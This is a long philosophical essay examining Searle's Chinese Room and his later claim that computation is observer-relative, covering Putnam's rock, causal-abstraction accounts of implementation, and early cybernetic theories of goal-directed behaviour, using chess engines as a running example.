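Exactly eight sets of three numbers add up to 15, and they are the three rows, the three columns and the two diagonals. Anyone who plays the number game is therefore making the moves of a game of noughts and crosses. Here is a game that a program might win:

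| Turn | Player | Number | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program | 5 | centre |
| 2 | Opponent | 3 | bottom middle |
| 3 | Program | 2 | top left |
| 4 | Opponent | 8 | bottom right |
| 5 | Program | 4 | bottom left |
| 6 | Opponent | 9 | middle left |
| 7 | Program | 6 | top right |

On turn 5 the program stops the opponent from making 3 + 8 + 4 and threatens to win with either 9 or 6. The opponent can take only one of them, so the program wins with 4 + 5 + 6, which is also a diagonal.

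Nothing in the program's rules determines whether it chose a number or the centre square when it opened with 5. Suppose it has nine memory cells and a list of the eight winning sets, and it begins with the cell that appears in the most sets. That cell appears in four sets, while four others appear in three each and the remaining four in two. This is true of the number five in one game and of the centre square in the other.

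A programmer writing noughts and crosses could number the squares this way and use addition as a quick test for a line. So even if a program adds the numbers up instead of using a list, it may not be dealing with numbers.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, calls two games formally equivalent when each position in one has a unique counterpart in the other, the starting positions correspond, and whenever a player can get from one position to another in one game, a player can get between their counterparts in the other. His example is a solitaire game with jumping pegs, which is equivalent to moving 33 marked dominoes between two baskets.

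The number game shows that the rules don't determine which of two things a symbol means, but not that the symbol means nothing. Perhaps it means both things, or only what they have in common, which is a certain place in a pattern of eight overlapping sets. Searle makes the stronger claim that the symbols mean nothing at all to the machine, and he needs the room thought experiments to support it.

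Suppose a child has learned the number game but has never seen noughts and crosses. When she takes 5, she has chosen a number, even though she makes the same moves as the program. The difference might lie in what else she knows about five, in her dealings with groups of five things, or in what she is conscious of thinking. Each of these has supporters who consider it the source of meaning.

### Programs on paper and programs that run

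A program printed in a book is a text that does nothing, while a program running on a computer is a physical process in which voltages cause other voltages. Several of Searle's critics, including Dennett, David Chalmers and Margaret Boden, think the first premise is true only of the text.

Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, so an argument of this form must go wrong when it moves from what is true of a recipe to what happens when somebody follows it.

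A defender of Searle can reply that the crumbliness comes from the flour and butter. A recipe specifies its ingredients, whereas a program can run on almost anything. Searle said that formal properties have no causal powers except to produce the next stage of the process. If one computer running a program has some further power, another system, such as the water pipes, could run the same program without that power.

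This reply works for crumbliness, which depends on the material, but it is less clear that it works for meaning. Every system that runs a given program has the same pattern of causes, in which each state leads to certain others and would have led to different ones if given different input. Functionalists hold that such a pattern is what makes a state a belief or a desire. Dennett says that programming something "is precisely what could give something a mind", although he doubts that anything but a brain could run the right program fast enough.

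Searle can therefore keep the first premise if "formal" covers the whole pattern of causes that all the running copies share. But the third premise then has to cover that pattern too. It seems plain that marks on paper do not produce their own meanings. Whether an organised causal process can do so is the very thing that functionalists and Searle disagree about. (He later argued that even a machine's syntax depends on an observer, which would undercut the functionalists in another way.)

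### Whether the whole system understands

The most common reply to Searle is that he looks for understanding in the wrong place. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book Searle had reviewed, made this reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that the man in the room acts as the central processor, which is only a small part of a computer, and that any understanding would be spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. Kurzweil wrote that he understands English even though none of his neurons do.

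Kurzweil also accused Searle of arguing in a circle by describing the man as "just a computer" and then concluding that computers do not understand. Searle answered that he starts from the fact that he himself does not understand Chinese and would not come to understand it by carrying out a program. The man has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and in Searle's view neither does the whole computer.

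In 1980 he had gone further and suggested that the man memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside the man, who still would not understand a word.

However, something can be true of a part of a person without being true of the person. Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Parts of the fielder's brain may solve difficult equations to guide the hand, although the fielder could not solve them and does not know they are being solved. Similarly, a system in the man's head might understand Chinese although the man does not.

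David Cole makes this easier to imagine with an operator who runs a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language. If anyone is giving these opinions, it is not the operator. Similarly, a man could memorize both an ordinary chess engine and the altered one that chooses moves that lead to its own checkmate, then run them on alternate days. If these engines have aims, the aims conflict and neither is his.

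So Searle cannot infer that a machine understands nothing just because its operator understands nothing. But his critics have not given a positive reason to think the whole system understands, and he complains that they simply insist on it. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. His critics need to explain which processes produce understanding and why those in the stomach do not.

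In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) estimated that a person following a program's rules by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols across a vast amount of paper. Programmers already treat one pattern as a number and another as a sound, and in a robot a pattern might be a belief or a goal. Searle would say that such a belief exists only in the programmers' interpretation. Moravec answered that a machine able to attribute beliefs to others could also attribute them to itself, and would then have them whatever outsiders thought.

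Self-attribution cannot be what first makes a machine's states about anything, because attributing a belief to something is itself a state about that thing. A machine whose states are not yet about anything cannot attribute beliefs to itself or anybody else. Self-attribution also could not give an ordinary chess engine's states meaning, since the engine does not attribute beliefs to anything.

Other critics ask how Searle knows that other people understand, if not from their behaviour. Searle replied that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, and that a program could produce the same behaviour without having what we attribute to them. He also thinks that a machine's behaviour stops being evidence of understanding once we know the machine works by shuffling symbols. This claim is open to question, because one could equally describe a brain as shifting chemicals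 that mean nothing by themselves.

### Meaning as a place among other symbols

William Rapaport has long argued that a system can get semantics from syntax if its symbols are linked in the right way. On his view, understanding a word means connecting it to concepts, which are also symbols in the system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of this kind of theory, a computer's state might represent a kiwi because it is connected to states for "bird" and "flightless", each of which gets its meaning from its own connections.

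This helps with the child in the number game. Her "five" is connected to "half of ten" and "one more than four", and the centre of a grid is not. A program with a wide enough network of such connections would seem to be dealing with numbers. Searle would answer that more connections are only more syntax. The number game gives him some support, since large systems can be formally equivalent to each other, just as small ones can. Extra connections can rule out noughts and crosses without guaranteeing that only one interpretation is left.

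How much this matters depends on what we expect of an interpretation. Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, starts from the adding machine. Addition relates numbers, but pressing buttons can only cause a machine to light up a display. Cummins calls the relation between the button presses and the displays g. The machine adds if there is some interpretation, I, of both as numbers such that

g(x) = y exactly when +(I(x)) = I(y)

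When the buttons we press stand for two numbers, the resulting display stands for their sum. Adding in this way is enough to make the machine's symbols represent numbers.

This meaning does not depend on the labels. Suppose someone swaps the caps on a calculator's 2 and 7 keys. Pressing the key marked 7, then plus, then 1 now displays 3. The key marked 7 means two in this machine, whatever "7" means to us. Cummins says the same about a failed bridge program that has a symbol called "Kclubs". The symbol means the king of clubs to the programmer, but it does not represent that card in the program if the program does not handle it as that card.

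An interpretation must also work without the interpreter doing the computation herself. This rules out interpreting an adding machine as multiplying. The machine displays 4 whether the inputs are 2 and 2 or 1 and 3, so the interpreter would have to read that display as 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, which she could do only by working out the products. Cummins also rejects a scheme in which the display "5" stands for Richard Nixon, but he admits that he has no general rule for excluding such cases.

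Even so, more than one good interpretation can remain. On this account, the program in the number game represents both numbers and squares, and it is a mistake to ask which it really represents. Cummins can accept this because he is explaining how computation works, and he does not think this kind of representation is the aboutness that thoughts have. On his account, a chess engine's symbols therefore have a meaning beyond what its programmers call them, but this does not contradict Searle's claim that the engine has no thoughts about chess.

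Dietrich argues more directly against Searle, claiming in this 1989 paper that nobody can understand a computer without ascribing content to its states. Suppose we find an unfamiliar calculator. Entering "2 + 2" produces nothing useful, but "2 2 +" gives 4, and "1 2 + 3 + 4 +" gives 10. We work out that it stores numbers in a pile, takes the top two off when it receives a plus, and puts their sum back on. We could not have worked this out, or noticed an error, without treating some of the machine's states as numbers.

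This is a convincing account of how people understand computers. But we may have to ascribe contents to a machine because we want to use it for arithmetic, and Searle already agrees that its symbols mean something to us.

Dietrich has another argument that does not depend on our understanding. When a program in the language Lisp evaluates "(+ x 1)", the machine must look up what x stands for, say "6". Dietrich concludes that x denotes something for the machine itself, and so computers do not manipulate symbols purely formally.

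A clerk could likewise follow an instruction to open drawer x and use the card inside without knowing what the card means. Dietrich accepts that for the machine x denotes only the expression "6", not the number six. He has therefore shown that one symbol can stand for another inside the machine, but not that any symbol there stands for something outside it. He also grants that computers may not be "understanders".

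### Connecting symbols to things

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one meaningless definition to the next for ever. Harnad proposed that some symbols must connect to things through the senses, in a system that can recognise those things and act on them. Other symbols can then get their meanings from definitions that use the connected ones.

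This is close to the robot reply, according to which a computer in a robot with cameras and arms could learn what a hamburger is by looking at hamburgers and handling them. On many theories of content, the right kind of connection to a thing is enough to give a symbol meaning, even if nobody interprets it. A photograph of Turing is a picture of Turing even if the viewer takes him for someone else. Philosophers disagree about which connections count, and some accept only those formed through learning.

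Searle had two answers to the robot reply. He said that anyone who makes it already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also imagined himself inside the robot, receiving the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols and handing out symbols that move the robot's arms, without knowing that he is doing either. Jerry Fodor objected that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between the symbols and the world, and that other kinds might work. Searle's second answer has the same weakness as his reply about memorizing the rules, because what the man doesn't know may not settle what the robot understands.

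The number game shows why Searle's first answer is stronger. Two robots could run the same program. When it outputs 5, one robot draws a cross in the middle of a grid and the other picks up a tile with five dots. If their symbols have different meanings, the program cannot be the reason, since it is the same in both. Anyone who accepts the robot reply should therefore accept the third premise.

But Searle's 1984 argument then cannot rule out meaning in the robots, because they have connections as well as a program. He needs a further reason to deny that they understand, and his later work suggests the reason is their lack of consciousness. Harnad partly agrees with him, because he thinks a grounded robot might still lack the feeling of understanding.

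### Whether a machine can literally play chess

The word "hamburger" refers to something outside language, but chess pieces may not need to refer to anything outside the game. Haugeland points out that to define a formal game we need only say what the tokens are, how they start and which moves are allowed. Nothing outside the game, such as the weather, affects it, and the tokens do not have to stand for anything. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems*, which follows Haugeland, therefore classes chess as a formal system that people can automate but that has no interpretation. Haugeland describes an automated chess system as a chess set that plays by itself.

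This weakens one of Searle's comparisons. He says that simulating thinking on a computer doesn't produce thinking, just as simulating digestion doesn't digest a pizza. But a computer that turns one legal chess position into another has made a chess move. AlphaZero played its training games without a board. The patterns in its memory could serve as the pieces, just as a bottle top can serve as a pawn, without having to stand for wooden pieces somewhere else.

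In his letter, Kurzweil similarly argued that a well-designed artificial stomach really would digest the pizza. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books that the phrase "functionally equivalent" obscures which functions are equivalent. His calculator is as good as he is at producing answers, but it lacks the conscious thoughts he has when he does arithmetic.

Searle separates Kasparov from Deep Blue in the same way. In the 1999 article he wrote that Kasparov was "quite literally, playing chess", because he was consciously studying the board, trying to find a move and thinking about victory and defeat, while nothing like this happened in the computer. Both played in Haugeland's sense, since both made legal moves in a game that one of them won, but only someone with a conscious mind can play in Searle's sense.

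We do not have to choose between these senses. If playing chess requires only making the moves, a machine can literally play it, even though its pieces refer to nothing. But then its playing does not show that it understands chess or wants to win.

Haugeland's point also fits the moves on the board better than the search behind them. To choose a move, an engine works through positions that have not occurred. A pattern in its memory that puts a rook on h4 three half-moves from now seems to be about a position the game might reach, rather than being a piece in the present position. Searle could reply that the engine is only running through many other little games. A critic could answer that the results of those games determine what the engine does in the real one, which brings back the question of whether such a role is enough for meaning.

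The man in the Chess Room has one advantage over the man in the Chinese Room. After enough games, he might work out from the symbols alone which moves the rules allow, which arrangements end the game and which of these the book's instructions tend to lead to. He would then know how to play chess, though he might not know its name. Searle would point out that he had learned this by thinking about the symbols, not just by following the book. He could also follow the book perfectly without caring who won.

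## Whether a machine's program exists apart from an observer

The Chinese Room argument assumes that a computer manipulates symbols. Ten years later, in his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle withdrew that assumption, writing that he had been wrong to treat a computer's syntax as unproblematic. A voltage is a physical fact about a chip, but in his view it is a symbol only because people use it as one. On this view, people assign programs to machines and could not discover one in a brain or anywhere else in nature.

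### Searle's argument of 1990

The argument runs as follows:

1. On the textbook definition, computation is the manipulation of symbols.
2. Every symbol consists of something physical, but being a symbol, or being the same symbol as another, is not a physical property.
3. So a system computes only relative to somebody who treats its states as symbols.
4. Therefore nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is in itself a digital computer.

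Searle compares computers with chairs. A rock may be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only if people use it or regard it as a chair. Similarly, he allows that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as the text editor vi running on his computer. The pattern would be real, but calling it a run of vi would add an interpretation. He therefore thinks the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, rather than being false. He compares it to asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book.

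His main evidence for the second premise is that a computer can be made of almost anything, including pigeons. He takes this as a sign that computation depends on an outside observer's interpretation. This inference is weak because a wave can also pass through water, steel or a stadium crowd, and it is a wave whether or not anyone interprets it as one.

Searle also claimed, more famously, that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He thought that somewhere in the wall there was a pattern of moving molecules with the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. If so, we learn nothing about the brain by saying that it computes.

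This claim matters less to Searle than to many of his critics. He thought a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring that each state of the program cause the next. He denied that this would make syntax independent of observers. Similarly, a law requiring every banknote to carry a watermark would exclude most pieces of paper, but a watermarked note would still be money only because people treat it as money. So a reply that excludes the wall may not answer his main argument.

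### Little men and nails

One response is to break a computation into simpler ones. To multiply six by eight, a computer adds six repeatedly. It adds by converting the numbers to 0s and 1s, which it handles with two-position switches. Dennett described this as replacing a clever homunculus, or little man in the machine, with a team of stupider ones, until the work is so simple that a switch can do it and no homunculus is needed.

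Searle answers that the same question applies to the switches as to the multiplication. Something must make one position a 0 and the other a 1, and he thinks this has to be a person outside the machine. For an ordinary computer that person is the user, but a brain has no user. So in his view the visual system computes shapes from shading only in the sense that a nail computes how far to sink into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood.

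Comparing an adding circuit to a nail is unfair because the circuit has a separate part that holds the carried digit, and changing that part's state changes the sum as the rules of addition predict. Nothing in a nail does a similar job. Searle would say that this is a difference between two physical patterns. But his critics can build on this difference, and most later theories of implementation are attempts to define it exactly.

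### Whether programs cause anything

Searle also argues that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. In his view, voltages open the gates, and the "1" we read into a voltage has no effect of its own.

He admits that this leaves a puzzle. People say that pressing a key had a certain effect because the computer was running the text editor vi and not emacs, and this sounds like an ordinary causal explanation. He compares it to explaining that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. The explanation works because somebody wrote the book that way. From the pattern alone, we can infer only that it has some cause, though we may be able to predict what comes next. A person doing long division is different because she consciously follows the rules, and this explains what she writes.

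But a pattern can explain something without adding a force of its own. A gas's temperature is just the motion of its molecules, yet raising the temperature makes a balloon expand. Suppose two computers with different chips run the same chess engine, and both reject a trap. An explanation in terms of voltages would be different for each computer. "It scored the trap at −1" is true of both, and it correctly implies that a high enough score would have made either computer choose the trap. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts the view that to explain an event is to find what would have made a difference to it. Scores explain moves in that sense. Searle could accept that the pattern makes this difference and still deny that it is a program.

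### One gate, two functions

The simplest example in Searle's favour is a circuit with two inputs and one output. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) uses it to argue that computation always depends on an observer. The first three columns give the voltages, and the other two show what those voltages represent under each code.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V counts as 1 | If 0 V counts as 1 |
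|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Some circuits output 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Nothing in such a circuit determines which voltage counts as 1. If 5 volts does, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. If 0 volts does, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same circuit computes OR.

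Under both codes, three combinations of inputs produce one output and the fourth produces the other. This would be true even if we used a different code for each wire. No choice of labels could therefore make the circuit detect whether exactly one input is 1, because a circuit that does this gives each output for two combinations.

AND and OR also have the same formal description. The circuit has two kinds of token, and the output is of one kind only when both inputs are of that kind. AND and OR differ in which token people read as "true", which is a matter of meaning. The example therefore shows that the circuit does not determine what its states mean, just as the number game showed this for a whole program. It does not show that an observer has to supply the two kinds of token.

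A harder case for Searle's critics is a gate that works with three voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count only the high voltage as 1, and OR if we count the middle voltage as 1 too. These two readings divide the voltages in different places, and both fit what the gate does. Neither swaps the names, since higher voltages count as 1 in both. The philosopher Shagrir argues that a single physical system can implement several complex programs at once.

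This shows that a machine may have more than one program, but not that any of them depends on an observer. A heart pumps and thumps at the same time whether or not anyone observes it. What the gate is connected to may also favour one way of dividing the voltages. If its output goes to a switch that opens only at the high voltage, the switch responds to low and middle voltages in the same way, whatever anyone calls them.

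### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam did much to establish the idea that minds are like programs, but he rejected it in *Representation and Reality* (1988). In an appendix he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

His target was a simple account of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. On this account, a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that whenever the program would go from one state to another, the system goes from a state that matches the first to a state that matches the second.

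We can match a rock's physical conditions to the states of an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Heat, light and gravity affect the rock all the time, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. If we watch it for seven minutes, we can number its conditions from 1 to 7, one for each minute. We then define A as "condition 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "condition 2, 4 or 6". Under these definitions, the rock alternates between A and B, just as the automaton does. We can do the same for any automaton by writing down the states it would pass through and matching each one to the rock's condition at that moment. A rock could therefore "run" a chess engine throughout its game against a grandmaster.

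Bishop and Nasuto use this to argue against the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. If it were enough, they say, rocks and clouds would be conscious too.

*Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, shows why it is odd to match a rock's states to a program's steps. We could also match the steps of any program to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then say that a list of whole numbers runs the program. The matching only lists the steps. For a chess engine, we would have to work out all the moves before we could write the matching down, so the rock would contribute nothing.

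### What the rock lacks

Putnam's matching covers only what actually happened. If the grandmaster had played a different move, the engine would have replied to it, but the rock would not have changed, and the matching does not specify what would have counted as its reply. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, therefore required the transitions to hold also in cases that did not arise.

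He found that this was still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock, which enters a new state at every step, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each setting of the dial can stand for a different starting state of the automaton. The dial then determines which run is under way, and the clock determines how far it has got. If someone had set the dial differently, the object would have gone through a different run, just as the automaton would have if it had started in a different state. So a clock and a dial are enough to implement any automaton that takes no input.

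Chalmers's solution was to require that each value in a program's state belong to its own part of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the program specifies. A state usually combines many values, such as the 64 numbers that record what is on each square of a chessboard. If something changed the number for h4 from "empty" to "white rook", the list of legal moves would have to change too. With 13 possible values for each square, there are 13^64 combinations, or about 2 × 10^71, and the right effects must follow from any of them. Neither a rock nor a clock with a dial has parts that meet these requirements.

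Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a more modest version of Putnam's claim, that any open physical system goes through the steps of one particular run of a program over a limited time. He thought this was enough to challenge computational theories of consciousness, since parts of a machine that do nothing during a run could hardly affect what it feels during that run. The reply is weaker for goals. Whether something has a goal depends partly on what it would do if conditions changed, so we also need to know about the cases that did not arise.

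Gualtiero Piccinini excludes the rock in another way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) summarises his mechanistic account, on which a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to rules. The names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the mechanism's response to different voltages determines which ones count as the same digit. Voltages from 4 to 5 volts, for example, count as the same digit if they all have the same effect on the next gate. The rock is not a computer because it has no such function. Computation is then only as independent of observers as functions are, and a chess engine seems to get its function from the people who built it.

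Bishop and Nasuto object that any account on which different machines can perform the same computation has to ignore some of their physical differences. They conclude that somebody must decide which machines count as performing the same computation. But satellites also differ greatly from one another, and the moon was a satellite before anybody had the word.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

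Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a precise version of the idea that a machine runs a program when its causes and effects mirror the program's. They describe both the machine and the program as sets of variables that affect one another. They write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the machine and H is the program. τ translates the machine's states into the program's. An intervention i is a change that someone makes to the machine from outside, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the program. To test the condition, we apply i to the machine, let it run and translate the result with τ. We also apply ω(i) to the program and run that. The two results must match for every intervention in the chosen set.

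Psychologists give children and animals a task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple program would check the first pair, check the second, and then compare the results. If the first pair is two diamonds and the second is a smiling face and a frowning one, the checks give "same" and "different", so the answer is no. If we change the second result to "same", the answer becomes yes. A neural network runs this program only if something inside it corresponds to that second result, so that setting it to "same" also changes the network's answer to yes.

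When researchers looked for such states in a network that had learned the task, they found the information spread over many artificial neurons, with no separate group for each check. They found the program after rotating the coordinates, much as one can describe a position on a map by distances north-east and south-east instead of north and east. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow this kind of translation before they test the condition.

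The difficulty is how much translation to allow. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is acceptable, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it, provided the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. This goes further than Putnam's result because the translated network, unlike the rock, responds to interventions exactly as the algorithm does. On this liberal definition, a network that played perfect chess could run both a program that looks ahead and one that looks up each position in an enormous table.

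Geiger and colleagues accept the result and keep the liberal definition, but argue that many true statements about what a network implements explain very little. Some of the translations are so contrived that Sutter's team had great trouble finding them, even though the theorem guaranteed they existed. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. If a child really does the task by judging sameness, she should manage it with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. A contrived translation that fits only the examples we have already tested gives no reason to expect this.

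That answer concedes part of Searle's point, since we choose which new cases we care about, but whether the child succeeds with the arrows does not depend on us. The theorem also applies only to networks that already solve the task, so it does not support the idea that a wall runs WordStar. It does not settle how a network gets its answers. The look-ahead experiments on Leela's network are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers overwrote the values for a single square and did not search through every possible translation.

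### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind revived Searle's argument in a new form. He accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage without an observer. But he thinks that turning stable voltages into symbols takes a further step, which he calls alphabetization, in which someone chooses a finite set of symbols and decides which physical states count as each one. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts changes the circuit but not the computation, because the designers chose to treat the two voltages as the same.

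Lerchner calls the person who makes these choices the mapmaker, and holds that a mapmaker must already have experiences and concepts. On his view, consciousness comes before computation, so computation cannot produce it. He illustrates this with a device that steps through a series of voltages. The series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and the voltages alone don't determine which it is.

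The melody is a poor example for his argument. The three readings assign different meanings to the voltages, so they show again that a machine's states do not determine their own meaning, but not that its syntax is up to us. The device also goes through only one series of states, like Putnam's rock, whereas a computer would respond differently to different inputs.

Ma and Kanai reply to Lerchner by distinguishing labels from groupings. They agree that labels are arbitrary. Calling a voltage "1", "0" or "middle C" does not change what anyone should expect the circuit to do, so a label cannot be wrong. But an experiment can show that a grouping is wrong, for example if someone puts 2.0 and 4.9 volts in the same group and the next gate opens at one but not the other. They consider the objection that choosing which changes to test already amounts to choosing an alphabet, and answer that this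 choice also leads to predictions that can fail.

They concede that a scientist has to decide where the system ends and which variables to measure, but they claim that once those decisions are made, the system's own responses determine the structure. For the gate with three voltages, two groupings pass every test, so the responses rule out many descriptions but may not leave only one.

A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), adds a stricter condition. An observer might devise a clever code under which a system's states follow some program, even for many different inputs. Kanai and Ma would say that the system implements the program but "intrinsically realizes" it only if each coded state is a real division in the system, one that affects how the system behaves when disturbed. This condition excludes Putnam's matching and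 probably the most contrived translations in Sutter's theorem.

Lerchner is right that engineers have to decide which voltages to treat alike before they can build a calculator. But once built, the circuit responds to those voltages in the same way whether or not the engineers are there. So a machine can require a mapmaker to design it without requiring one to operate.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "computation". Searle never denied that nature contains real patterns, and he could say that Ma and Kanai have described one very carefully. They accept that anyone who reserves the word for symbols with an outside interpreter may not consider their view a theory of computation. A definition cannot settle the question that matters for minds, which is whether such a pattern can do what people expected programs to do.

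### Whether Searle can keep both arguments

Searle's Chinese Room argument seems to treat a program as something definite that a machine really has, but by 1990 he denied that any machine has a program apart from an observer. He can reconcile the two by treating the earlier argument as conditional, so that it claims only that even if a computer did have a program of its own, that would not be enough for understanding.

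According to Searle, a person who consciously follows instructions really does have a program, while a mechanical computer "is not literally following any rules at all". The man in the Chess Room therefore also differs from the computer he is supposed to match, because he consciously follows rules and the computer only behaves as if it did. Searle might welcome this difference, since if following the rules does not give the man any understanding, merely behaving as if it followed them should not give a computer any.

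But if Searle keeps both arguments, he can no longer say that Deep Blue fails to understand because it has only syntax, since on his later view it has no syntax of its own. It has voltages that cause other voltages, much as a brain has chemicals that cause other chemicals. The brain has no syntax of its own either, and it thinks. Searle can still claim that a program cannot make a machine think, because a program is only a description. But a machine might think because of its physical organisation, as he allows. To show that Deep Blue does not think, he would have to show that its circuits lack something that brains have, and neither argument does this.

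### What this means for the engine's apparent goal

Whether an engine aims at the highest score can depend on how we read its bits. In the usual code for whole numbers, swapping every 0 and 1 turns a number x into −x − 1. Suppose a circuit receives the scores 9,997 and 3 and passes on the larger. If we label each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0, the same circuit receives −9,998 and −4 and passes on the smaller. The engine then looks for the lowest score instead of the highest. Reversing the signs in the program would change the machine, but swapping the labels does not, so the engine plays the same winning move under both codes.

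If Searle is right, we are describing our own interpretation of the engine when we say "it is trying to maximise its score". The same would be true when we say "it is searching through possible moves", so a goal that consisted in running such a program could not be the engine's own. Bishop and Nasuto make a similar point with a chess program that controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. Each lamp stands for a square, and its colour depends on the piece there. They say there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it.

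If Searle's critics are right, there is a fact about what the machine is doing that does not depend on an observer, although it is not a fact about chess. Whether the machine drives a chessboard or a strip of lights, it generates alternatives, compares them and acts on the result. It also steers towards a particular class of patterns, and would take another route to them if the first were blocked. Calling those patterns checkmates or light displays does not change which patterns they are. The machine's apparent goal would therefore have a basis in the machine itself, but this would not show that the machine wants to reach those patterns, or that anything in it is about a king.

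## What it takes for a system to have a goal

A chess engine steers towards a class of patterns and tries another route if something blocks the first. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, but hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal. So a goal requires either a special kind of steering or something besides steering. An account of goals should explain what the marble lacks and give a sensible answer for the chess engine, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship.

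### Control by error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led them to write a short essay on purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else.

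"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that only some machines are "intrinsically purposeful", such as a target-seeking torpedo. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can just as easily fire it at random.

The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the gap between its present state and its goal controls what it does next. Suppose it points 10 degrees to the right of the ship, and at each step it turns back by k times the error. Each error is then (1 − k) times the one before. If k is 0.5, the errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the torpedo settles on course. If k is 2.5, they are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75, so the torpedo swings wider and wider and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients whose cerebellum is damaged. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink,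 the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

Feedback explains how a goal can guide behaviour without the future affecting the present. A homing torpedo, for example, steers toward a ship by responding to where the ship is now.

The thermostat also works by negative feedback. The marble is hard to exclude because, near the bottom of a round bowl, the force on it is roughly −kx, where x is its distance from the lowest point. Like the torpedo's correction, this force grows with the error and points back towards the bottom. The two differ in what powers the correction. In the torpedo, a faint sound controls a rudder and a motor that have their own supply of energy. The marble has only its weight and the energy of whatever pushed it, and Rosenblueth and colleagues classed behaviour as passive if all its energy comes from the immediate input.

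The engine only partly fits the account. It learns the opponent's reply after each move and adjusts, but it receives no signal from the goal while it is choosing a move. A snake striking at a frog is similar, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such strikes purposeful but without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. Unlike a device that only reduces its present error, the engine can also give up its queen, which makes its count of material much worse, because it has found a checkmate a few moves later.

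### Taylor's objections

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that it is hard to identify an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. Any state in which a process ends could be taken for its goal. For example, a torpedo that runs out of fuel ends up on the seabed, and Taylor's opponents need a reason not to call the seabed its goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Taylor had also criticised their definition of behaviour and their claim that a system can reach a final condition. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, repeats an example from the reply. A weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer did not intend this. The designer's intention therefore does not settle what the weapon is directed at.

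Taylor replied that they had cleared up some difficulties but not the fundamental ones. He thought purpose requires belief and desire, in a broad sense of both words. If a chair collapses under a man, we may say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

### One end, several routes

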